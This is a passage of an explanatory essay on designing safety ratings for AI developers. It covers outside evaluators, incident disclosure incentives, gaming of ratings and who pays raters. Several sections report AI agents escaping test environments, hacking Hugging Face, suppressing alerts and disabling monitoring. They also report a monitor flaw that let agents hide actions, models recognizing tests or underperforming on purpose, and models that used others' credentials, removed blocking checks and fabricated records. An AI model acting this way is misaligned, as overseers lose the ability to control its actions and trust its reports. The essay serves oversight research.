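OpenAI's third evaluator, METR, will look for misbehavior in the company's largest training run of one kind. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

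Critics have focused on the limits on these evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

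Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. That right also helps raters, who can then use the refusal as evidence in their scoring.

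For a rating of safety practices, what the four evaluators study matters more than their lack of Slack access. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may learn a great deal about its models without helping a rater tell whether the company kept its commitments.

Access is also of limited use without enough time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

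Anthropic has set out four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). A rater could score each developer's evaluators on these conditions. Anthropic would lose points on freedom to publish because SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

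The AI Safety Index already asks about independence. According to the Future of Life Institute, questions 17 and 18 of its 2026 survey ask companies to describe their relationship with each outside evaluator, including:

- financial ties
- governance ties
- material commercial dependency

To answer honestly about Accenture, another of its evaluators, Anthropic would have to disclose that it pays for the work and that the two companies run a joint business group. The answers are self-reported, but a rater could easily verify many of them by asking the evaluators the same questions.

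### Nine candidate indicators

The next table applies this to nine indicators that a rating might use. The costs are rough estimates.

| Indicator | Who can check it | Cost of checking | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | The testers, who can confirm their dates, access and right to publish | Low to confirm, high to carry out | Tests that the developer didn't allow |
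| Security of model weights | A security auditor under a confidentiality agreement | High, especially with attempted break-ins | Most of the defenses, and thefts that nobody noticed |
| Whistleblower protection | Anyone can read a published policy; current and former staff know how it works in practice | Low for the policy, moderate for interviews | Concerns that staff were afraid to raise |
| Safety staffing | An auditor with payroll records | Low with access; outsiders can only estimate | Whether safety staff can delay a release |
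| Incident record | Victims, regulators, and evaluators who can search the logs | Low for public incidents, high for a search | Incidents that nobody detected or disclosed |
| Bug bounties | Anyone can read the terms, and researchers can report a flaw | Low | Reports that the developer wrongly rejected |
| Safeguards under attack | Anyone with access to the released model | Moderate, but repeated for every new version | Attacks that nobody tried, and internal versions with fewer safeguards |
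| Checks on internal deployment | Evaluators inside the company | High | Systems outside the agreed scope |
| Following its own safety framework | An auditor with records of release decisions | High, and repeated every year | Informal pressure on the people who decide |

A rater could already use bug bounties, outside testing and how well safeguards withstand attack as indicators. It can check bug bounties and safeguards without the developer's help, and for outside testing it needs only a reply from the testers. Bug bounties reveal the least, because a developer can offer generous rewards for reporting flaws without fixing them.

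The security of model weights is probably the hardest indicator to score. The AI Safety Index leaves it out, and outsiders can't test it without trying to steal the model. As a compromise, a security auditor could examine the defenses in private and publish only the level of attacker those defenses could probably stop. Until such audits exist, the rating should show "not verified" instead of a score.

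Whistleblower protection is harder to verify than it looks. The Future of Life Institute devotes 16 of its 35 survey questions to companies' whistleblowing policies, but, as Meta's record showed, a good policy may not protect staff in practice. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Without the full facts, an outsider can't tell whether the company was enforcing a reasonable rule or discouraging frankness. A rater would need to interview staff, preferably with the developer's guarantee that it won't punish them for taking part.

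A developer's safety staff are easy to count, but the number is hard to interpret. A developer can enlarge its safety team by transferring spam-filter engineers to it, and even a truly large team can't do much if managers ignore it. A better indicator is how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one, though only an auditor could check that.

METR has already tested checks on internal deployment at two companies. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In July and August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide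 hundreds of actions. OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

The rater should give a developer credit for allowing the test, for letting the testers publish, and for fixes that the testers have confirmed. So far, OpenAI would earn the first credit and part of the second. Deducting points for each vulnerability found would be a mistake, because a developer that never invited testers would then score best.

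The rater can also encourage developers to provide better evidence by limiting how many points an indicator earns on weak evidence. For example, full outside testing might earn at most 10 percent of the available points on a bare statement, 40 percent on a published document, 70 percent if an evaluator of the developer's choosing confirms it and 100 percent after an audit. A developer that did test for three weeks could then more than double its points by letting an auditor read the contract. A developer that claimed three weeks but tested for only four days would do better to refuse the audit, but readers would see its lower score.

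### When honesty lowers the score

A rater that deducts points for every known safety incident gives developers a reason to hide them.

OpenAI announced in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity test environments and entered outside organizations' systems. A simple count of known incidents makes both companies look worse than a developer that failed to notice the same behavior in its own agents, or noticed it and didn't disclose it.

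California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the Hugging Face attack only one of 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena in October, so OpenAI may not have volunteered the number. No comparable figure exists for most of its competitors, so a ranking that used it would mainly measure which companies had disclosed a number.

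Existing ratings treat disclosure inconsistently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives credit for disclosing major security incidents. The AI Safety Index has one indicator that rewards companies for reporting serious incidents and another that assesses their record of publicly reported incidents and how they responded. If reviewers weight the indicators in each domain equally, the incident record counts slightly more than the reporting, so a developer that discloses a bad incident could lose slightly more than it gains. The evidence for the index's latest edition predates the Hugging Face attack, so the next panel will have to decide how to treat it.

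We can compare the remedies using Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers from earlier. Both run the same number of agents for a year. Alder's agents escape their test environments 20 times. Its monitoring catches 18 of the escapes, and Alder publishes all 18. Birch's agents escape 60 times. Its weaker monitoring also catches 18, but Birch publishes only 2 and conceals the other 16.

The table shows the points each developer would lose under five rules. Birch's result can depend on whether victims or staff reveal any of the concealed incidents.

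| Rule | Alder | Birch, if two concealed incidents come out | Birch, if none come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 1 point per known incident | −18 | −4 | −2 |
| Ignore incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deduct 1 point per disclosed incident and 10 per concealed one that comes out | −18 | −22 | −2 |
| Deduct nothing for disclosed incidents and 10 points per concealed one that comes out | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Let outsiders search a tenth of each company's logs and deduct 1 point per incident they find | −2 | −6 | −6 |

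A simple count of reported incidents rates Birch well above Alder, even though Birch's agents escaped three times as often. Alder loses points because it monitors its agents properly and reports truthfully on them. Leaving incidents out of the rating removes that unfairness, but it also discards some of the best evidence of what goes wrong inside these companies.

A heavier penalty for concealment works only if concealed incidents come to light often enough. Let D be the deduction for disclosing an incident, P the penalty for concealing one that later comes out, and q the chance that it comes out. A developer that cares only about its score does better by staying silent when

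q × P < D

With a deduction of 1 and a penalty of 10, a developer gets a better rating by concealing incidents if fewer than 10 percent of them are discovered. In the example, 2 of Birch's 16 are discovered, or 12.5 percent, so concealment lowers its rating slightly more than disclosure would have. If its agents had attacked systems whose owners keep poor records, the incidents might well have stayed hidden.

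If the rater deducts nothing for disclosed incidents, a developer can never improve its score by hiding one, however small the chance of discovery. But a developer that discloses 500 escapes then scores the same as one that discloses 5. The rule also seems too lenient for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days.

Letting outsiders search the logs is the best remedy because it is the only rule that ranks the two developers correctly whether or not anything leaks. It also finds incidents that Birch's own monitoring missed. The example assumes that outsiders recognize every incident in their sample, which is optimistic because the Hugging Face investigators struggled with the volume of material. Outsiders would also need similar access at every company. METR might manage such a search at Anthropic now, but its current agreement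 with OpenAI covers only one training run.

Until outsiders can do this everywhere, a rater should distinguish near misses from harm to others. If an agent escapes its test environment but touches nobody else's systems, usually only the developer knows, so the rater should not deduct points for disclosing it. An incident that harms outsiders should bring a deduction even if the developer reports it promptly, because the law firm has good reason to care, and concealing it should bring a much larger one. If the deductions are 2 points for a disclosed incident and 10 for a concealed one, the developer does better to disclose when the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. Whistleblower protection helps by raising that chance.

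The rater can score the underlying fault separately. Bonta alleges that before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If evaluators confirmed that, OpenAI should lose points for weak checks on internal deployment. A developer that reported no incidents but had equally weak checks would lose the same points once evaluators tested them. Developers should earn no points for reporting no incidents unless outsiders have tested whether their monitoring would catch one.

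Raters should also score a developer's response to an incident separately. They could ask victims how soon the developer warned them and ask investigators what they were able to examine. Giving a bonus for each disclosed incident would be less sensible, because developers could collect points by reporting trivial ones.

None of these rules removes the legal risk of disclosure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. Whatever the outcome, lawyers at other companies may now advise them to publish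 less, and a slightly higher rating won't change that advice. The public record would depend less on developers if evaluators could publish incidents without the developer's consent, as METR can at Anthropic.

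## How ratings are gamed and what resists it

A developer games a rating when it gets a higher score without a matching rise in safety, for example by concealing incidents. Its motive doesn't matter. A developer that hires outside testers only to earn points isn't gaming the rating if it fixes the dangers they find, because its models become safer. A score can also be too high by accident, for instance when a test's questions end up in a model's training data.

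Companies can also pursue a better rating honestly, by making their products safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organization funded by insurers, began rating cars on side crashes in 2003, when only about one model in five earned its top rating of "good". By the time it introduced a tougher test, almost all did, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. A 2011 study of ten years of crashes found that drivers of cars rated good were 70 percent less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

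A rater can often tell gaming from real improvement by measuring the same kind of safety in a way the developer hasn't prepared for. Most of a real improvement should also show up on the second measure.

The table gives an AI example of each of the five main forms of gaming.

| Form of gaming | Example | Actual or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| False or inflated reports | A system card claims three weeks of outside testing that lasted four days | Hypothetical |
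| Moving effort from unscored to scored work | A developer takes engineers off monitoring its internal agents, which the rater can't see, and has them test models before release | Hypothetical |
| Tuning to a known test | A model has already met a public benchmark's questions in training | Actual, though often unintended |
| Choosing what gets rated | In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in the Arena ranking and released a different version to the public | Actual, but Arena ranks how much people like a model's answers, not its safety |
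| Lobbying over criteria | A developer persuades the rater to give full marks for a written whistleblowing policy without interviewing staff | Hypothetical |

Tuning to a known test includes benchmark contamination, in which a model's training data contain the test. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for it by writing more than a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, while many of the most advanced models did about as well as on the original benchmark. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that in a later study of nine leading models, the best could name specific benchmarks they recognized. That suggests they had seen the benchmarks or descriptions of them, but doesn't show that their developers deliberately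 trained them on the tests. Outsiders can rarely settle the question, since none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Why a good measure stops working

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

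Suppose that careful developers give outside testers three weeks and careless ones give them four days. The law firm can then infer a lot about a developer from the length of testing, including things nobody scored, such as whether managers listen to the testers. Once a rater gives points for length, careless developers book three weeks too and ignore the results. The rater still measures length correctly, but length no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

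Ratings are gamed more quickly when what they measure is further from the outcome that matters. A crash test is a small sample of real crashes, so a carmaker has to build a stronger car to pass it. The number of weeks testers spent with a model is much further from the harm a buyer wants to avoid.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured work matters enough, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

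As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a developer has ten units of safety effort. It can use them to test models before release, which a rating scores, or to monitor the agents it runs internally, which the rating leaves out. In each task, the first unit of effort prevents ten accidents a year, the second prevents nine, and so on, down to one for the tenth.

| Units on testing (scored) | Units on monitoring (unscored) | Accidents prevented by testing | Accidents prevented by monitoring | Total |
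|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 | 4 | 45 | 34 | 79 |
| 8 | 2 | 52 | 19 | 71 |
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Without a rating, a developer that wants to prevent as many accidents as possible splits its effort equally between testing and monitoring. If it moves one unit of effort from monitoring to testing, testing prevents five more accidents and monitoring prevents six fewer, so one more accident happens overall. Moving a second unit adds another three accidents, a third adds another five and a fourth adds another seven.

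Now suppose the rating rewards the developer for each unit of testing, and the developer values that reward as much as preventing six accidents. It moves three units to testing and stops, because the loss from moving a fourth would outweigh the reward. The rater sees testing improve by 30 percent, from 40 accidents prevented to 52, while the total number prevented falls from 80 to 71. If the developer valued the reward at only two accidents, it would move one unit and the total would fall to 79. Raters therefore have a reason to keep the points for any single indicator modest while important work remains unscored.

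A rating lowers total safety when neglecting the unscored task allows more additional accidents than extra work on the scored task prevents. But a developer that starts with two units on testing and eight on monitoring becomes safer by moving one to five units from monitoring to testing. The rating can also lead a developer to spend more on safety overall. If a developer that starts with an equal split adds three units of testing and takes only one from monitoring, it prevents 86 accidents. If it takes two from monitoring, it prevents 79, slightly fewer than before.

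A careless developer that does no monitoring can't cut it to make room for more testing, so extra testing can only help. The risk is greatest at developers that were already doing useful work the rater couldn't see.

### Cars, emissions and surgeons

Euro NCAP admits that carmakers optimize for its tests. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, called this "the downside of Euro NCAP" (Smy, *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*). For three decades the programme mostly tested cars at fixed settings, such as one speed and one amount of overlap between the car and the barrier, so a manufacturer could engineer its car for those settings and ignore others.

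Euro NCAP now defines a range of speeds and configurations for crash-avoidance technology and can test anything within it. Its 2026 rules also include tests of speed-sign recognition on real roads. It plans to extend road testing to other driver-assistance systems in 2029, with test drivers covering long distances in varied conditions.

IIHS measured how cars with good ratings in one crash test performed in a crash that the test didn't cover. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side at 40 mph. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was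 poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test, and a door opened.

Improving the driver's side first was partly a sensible choice. Every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, a later IIHS study of real crashes, found that the driver-side test had helped. But a buyer who took "good" to cover the passenger as well would have been misled. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of the same mistake in AI, where people read results from a narrow test as evidence of broader safety.

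Inspecting the cars wouldn't have revealed the weakness. Two of the SUVs looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off but held up much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. A rater who only reads safety frameworks could be fooled in a similar way.

IIHS also ran an older test, with a wider overlap, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Countries with right-hand drive run that test on the opposite side, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has to protect both sides of the car. Only IIHS ran the narrower test. An AI developer that faces several raters with different tests likewise has less room to tune its models for any one test.

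Volkswagen went much further than protecting only the tested side. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A stricter laboratory limit would have accomplished little, because the software would still have detected the test.

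Surgeons can improve their scores by choosing which patients to treat. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But the adjustment used only patients' records, and surgeons could notice risks in person that the records left out. In one survey, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

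*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these two states with the rest of the country, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It looked separately at patients who had bypass surgery and at everyone admitted with a heart attack, because surgeons can choose which patients get bypass surgery but not which are admitted with a heart attack. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than the trend elsewhere predicted. Their hospital use in the year before surgery fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such decline.

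Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients overall. Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, which they attribute to surgeons operating on healthier people. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent.

The study also found a benefit, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. It covers only the first few years, before hospitals had much time to improve. According to Healthcare Economist's *do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), later research found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public, so a rater can't easily prevent patient selection by hiding the results without also losing the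 better care.

An AI developer could select its customers in the same way. If a rater counted harmful incidents per million uses, a careful developer could raise its score by turning away high-risk customers such as hospitals, which might then buy from a developer with weaker safeguards. A rater should therefore compare developers on similar uses. It should also include every model they run, not only those they submit for rating.

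### When models recognize the test

AI models can now sometimes recognize a safety test and behave differently in it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to do this in emissions tests, but an AI model can do it without anyone programming it to, which can distort a score even if the developer is honest.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It also warns that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, on its own or because people told it to, and so appear to need fewer safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

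A model that recognizes it is being tested may look safer than it is. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, provides some evidence for this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion didn't appear to influence behavior systematically.

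OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

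The results depended most on what the models inferred the test was about. It tested whether they respected warnings. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where they identified this correctly, but in only 22.8 percent of attempts where they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found experimentally that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

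Such gaps could reverse a ranking. Suppose one model scores 60 percent in the test and does 10.2 points better in real use, while another scores 50 percent and does 37.4 points better. The second model ranks lower on the test but succeeds more often in real use, 87.4 percent of the time against 70.2. The tests only approximately matched real situations, and six models are a small sample. Still, the range of gaps suggests that a rater can't correct for recognition by adjusting every score by the same amount.

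Adjusting each score for how well the model detects tests doesn't look promising. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could detect tests better than chance. But this ability was only weakly related to how a model's behavior changed, so no single awareness score was a reliable guide to a model's safety in use.

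### Countermeasures

Secret questions are a good defense against tuning. A rater can publish what it will test and the range it will draw from, as Euro NCAP does, and keep the individual questions private. Suppose a developer's model refuses 95 percent of the dangerous requests on the published half of a test and 60 percent on an equally difficult secret half. The secret half lowers the overall score from 95 to 77.5 percent, and the 35-point gap between the halves is evidence of tuning.

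When a rater keeps its test questions secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair. The secrecy also doesn't last long, because sending the questions to a model on its developer's servers may reveal them to the developer. Publishing the questions after each edition and never reusing them would address both problems, but a model could still recognize that an unfamiliar question is a test.

Changing the whole test helps when most companies have learned to pass it. All 20 small SUVs in the first round of IIHS's tougher side test had good ratings in the old test, but their new results ranged widely. OpenAI goes further by giving auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, as *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records.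 This kind of search gives developers no fixed list of questions to prepare for, but companies that went through different searches are harder to compare.

Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby for easier criteria. The rater should publish what they ask for and which requests it accepts.

Testing the released product prevents a developer from submitting a specially prepared version. The rater should buy access as an ordinary customer would, preferably without the developer knowing which account is the rater's. This secrecy makes the rating somewhat less transparent during the test, but the rater can publish its method afterwards.

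The rater should also test the model inside the kind of software that customers use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models this way and collected about 60,000 results. One arrangement, which split tasks into parts and sent each part to the model separately, produced one additional failure for every 14 cases. A law firm might use such software to review a long contract, and a test of the model alone would overstate its safety for that use. But product tests can't cover models that a developer uses only internally.

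Capping a developer's grade based on its weakest area can keep the developer from neglecting one scored task to improve another. In the example with ten units of effort, if a rater could measure both tasks and based the grade on the weaker one, the developer would do best by splitting its effort equally. IIHS adopted a milder version after its passenger-side study. From the 2018 model year, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side result to earn the highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*.

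A cap doesn't encourage work that the rater can't measure, and it may draw more effort away from that work if the developer has to improve its weakest scored area. It also hides a developer's strengths unless the rater publishes the grade for each area.

An expiry date on a rating stops a developer from advertising an old result for a model it has since changed. The test needs an expiry date too. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. If ratings expire often, buyers will sometimes have no current grade, and a developer that updates its models often may be unrated for much of the year. The rater could keep expired results public, marked with their dates and model versions.

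None of this catches a developer that lies about its practices. For that, the rater needs random checks and penalties. Let G be what the developer gains from a false claim, L everything it loses if a check exposes the claim, and q the chance of such a check. The developer expects to gain G − q × L by lying, compared with nothing by reporting honestly. A developer that cares only about money therefore reports honestly if

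q × L > G

Suppose a developer saves $2 million by giving outside testers four days while claiming it gave them three weeks. If exposure would cost it $8 million in contracts, the rater has to check more than 25 percent of such claims to make lying unprofitable on average.

| Chance of a check | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Gain from lying | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 million | $0.8 million | $2 million | No |
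| 30% | $8 million | $2.4 million | $2 million | Yes |
| 10% | $25 million | $2.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| 100% | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | No |

The last row uses the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If that fine were the only penalty, developers would profit from lying even if the state caught them every time.

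The rater's own penalty must also do more than correct the score. If the developer loses only the undeserved points and what they earned it, L is no larger than G, and lying is profitable whenever there is any chance of escaping a check. Checks also miss some false claims. If an auditor notices only 80 percent of them, the expected loss in the second row falls from $2.4 million to $1.92 million, and lying becomes profitable again.

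A rater with a small budget can make its checks a stronger deterrent by investigating a developer's other claims whenever it catches one lie. Suppose a developer lies about four releases in a year, gains $2 million from each lie, and faces a 10 percent chance of a check on each release. The chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If any check exposes all four lies and each lie then costs the developer $8 million, the expected loss is about $11 million, more than the total gain of $8 million.

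The rater should announce how often it checks developers, but not when or which ones. Readers will have to accept some findings without seeing the evidence, because the auditor works with confidential files. The developer should get a chance to reply before the rater publishes an accusation, even though this delays the news for buyers.

Large penalties may also lead developers to make vaguer claims, such as that their outside testing was "extensive". Such claims should earn no points. Even frequent checks and large penalties won't deter dishonesty if a lenient auditor reports nothing.

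## Who issues the rating and who pays for it

An auditor that needs a developer to hire it next year has a reason to overlook the four days of testing, but an auditor the developer doesn't pay may never see the developer's contract with the testers. The table compares four ways to organize a rating or the checks behind it.

| Who rates or certifies | Example | Access | Who pays | Main threat to independence | Legal risk |
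|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity that rates unasked | AI Safety Index | Public documents and whatever developers volunteer | Donors | Donors' interests and the charity's own campaigns | Defamation suits by rated companies |
| A certifier that the developer hires | ISO/IEC 42001 auditors | Wide, within the agreed scope | The developer | Fear of losing the client | Claims by clients or by people the certificate misled |
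| A body that the state licenses | California's planned independent verification organizations | Whatever the developer agrees to, unless a law requires more | Usually the developer | The same fear, with a license at stake on the other side | Loss of the license, plus a certifier's usual risks |
| An industry body | The American film rating board | Whatever companies agree to share | The companies | The companies run it | Antitrust suits by excluded rivals |

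No developer pays for the AI Safety Index, so none can cancel a contract over a bad grade. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, and later founded xAI. xAI received an F, which suggests that the donation did not lead to lenient grading.

American law protects unsolicited ratings fairly well. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against a Colorado school district that had sued the credit rating agency Moody's. The district had hired other agencies to rate its bonds, and Moody's published a negative assessment of them anyway. The court treated the assessment as protected opinion. A rater that falsely states that a developer skipped its tests would have a weaker defense, and defending even an unsuccessful suit could bankrupt a small charity.

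A nonprofit that wants access to a developer can become dependent on it even without charging a fee. METR used about $400,000 in free AI model credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

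Industry bodies can get excellent access if they keep the results private. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant and grades it. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives do, and they can embarrass a colleague whose plant does badly. AI developers could set up a similar body, and it might well make them safer, but the law firm wouldn't see its ratings.

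Companies can also use an industry standard to shut out a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a standards association to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against them stand in 1988. Large AI developers could similarly write a safety standard that only a company with their budget could meet.

### What happens when the rated party pays

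Bond rating agencies originally charged investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. A common explanation is that they switched partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A public AI rating has the same problem, since a law firm or anyone else can read it for free.

The switch to charging issuers provides unusually good evidence of how the practice affects ratings, because Moody's made it several years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came among bonds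 where Standard & Poor's had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

The conflict was worse for the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. A bank could ask several agencies how they would probably rate a security and then hire the most generous. A few large banks also brought the agencies a lot of repeat business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Leniency was not the only cause, since the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

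AI developers would have even more leverage over a certifier than those banks had. If a certifier's only clients were nine developers of equal size, losing one would cost it 11 percent of its income.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier can tell buyers very little without ever lying. In its model, a monopoly certifier learns the true quality of each product and chooses in advance what to reveal and what to charge.

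Suppose five developers each have one contract to sell, and their models are worth $60,000, $70,000, $80,000, $90,000 and $100,000 to a buyer who knows their quality. If the certifier charges each developer $15,000 to publish its model's exact value, the top three pay. Buyers offer the other two the average of their values, $65,000. The developer with the $80,000 model is just willing to pay, because it would net $65,000 either way. The certifier earns $45,000, and no other fee would earn it more.

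Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every developer that pays. If all five have one, buyers pay each developer the average value of $80,000. If buyers assume that any developer without a certificate is the worst of the five, they offer it $60,000. Each developer is therefore willing to pay up to $20,000 for the certificate.

| What the certificate reveals | Best fee | Who buys it | Certifier's income |
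|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | $15,000 | The best three developers | $45,000 |
| Only that the developer has a certificate | $20,000 | All five developers | $100,000 |

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier more than doubles its income by revealing nothing to buyers about a product's quality. In a version where some products aren't worth selling, it reveals only whether a product is worth selling. This may help to explain why certifiers so often sell a simple pass.

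Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, whereas the bond agencies' competition for business encouraged leniency. In his model, certifiers commit to a public rule and buyers know exactly what each certificate means, but investors before 2008 couldn't easily see that an agency had relaxed its standards for mortgage securities. An AI rater should therefore publish its scoring rules before it sees a developer's evidence, and publish every domain grade afterwards.

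In 2010 the US Senate voted for a system in which a board would assign a rating agency to each new structured security, so that the issuer couldn't choose its own. The final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never introduced the system. A field experiment in India was already testing the same idea.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

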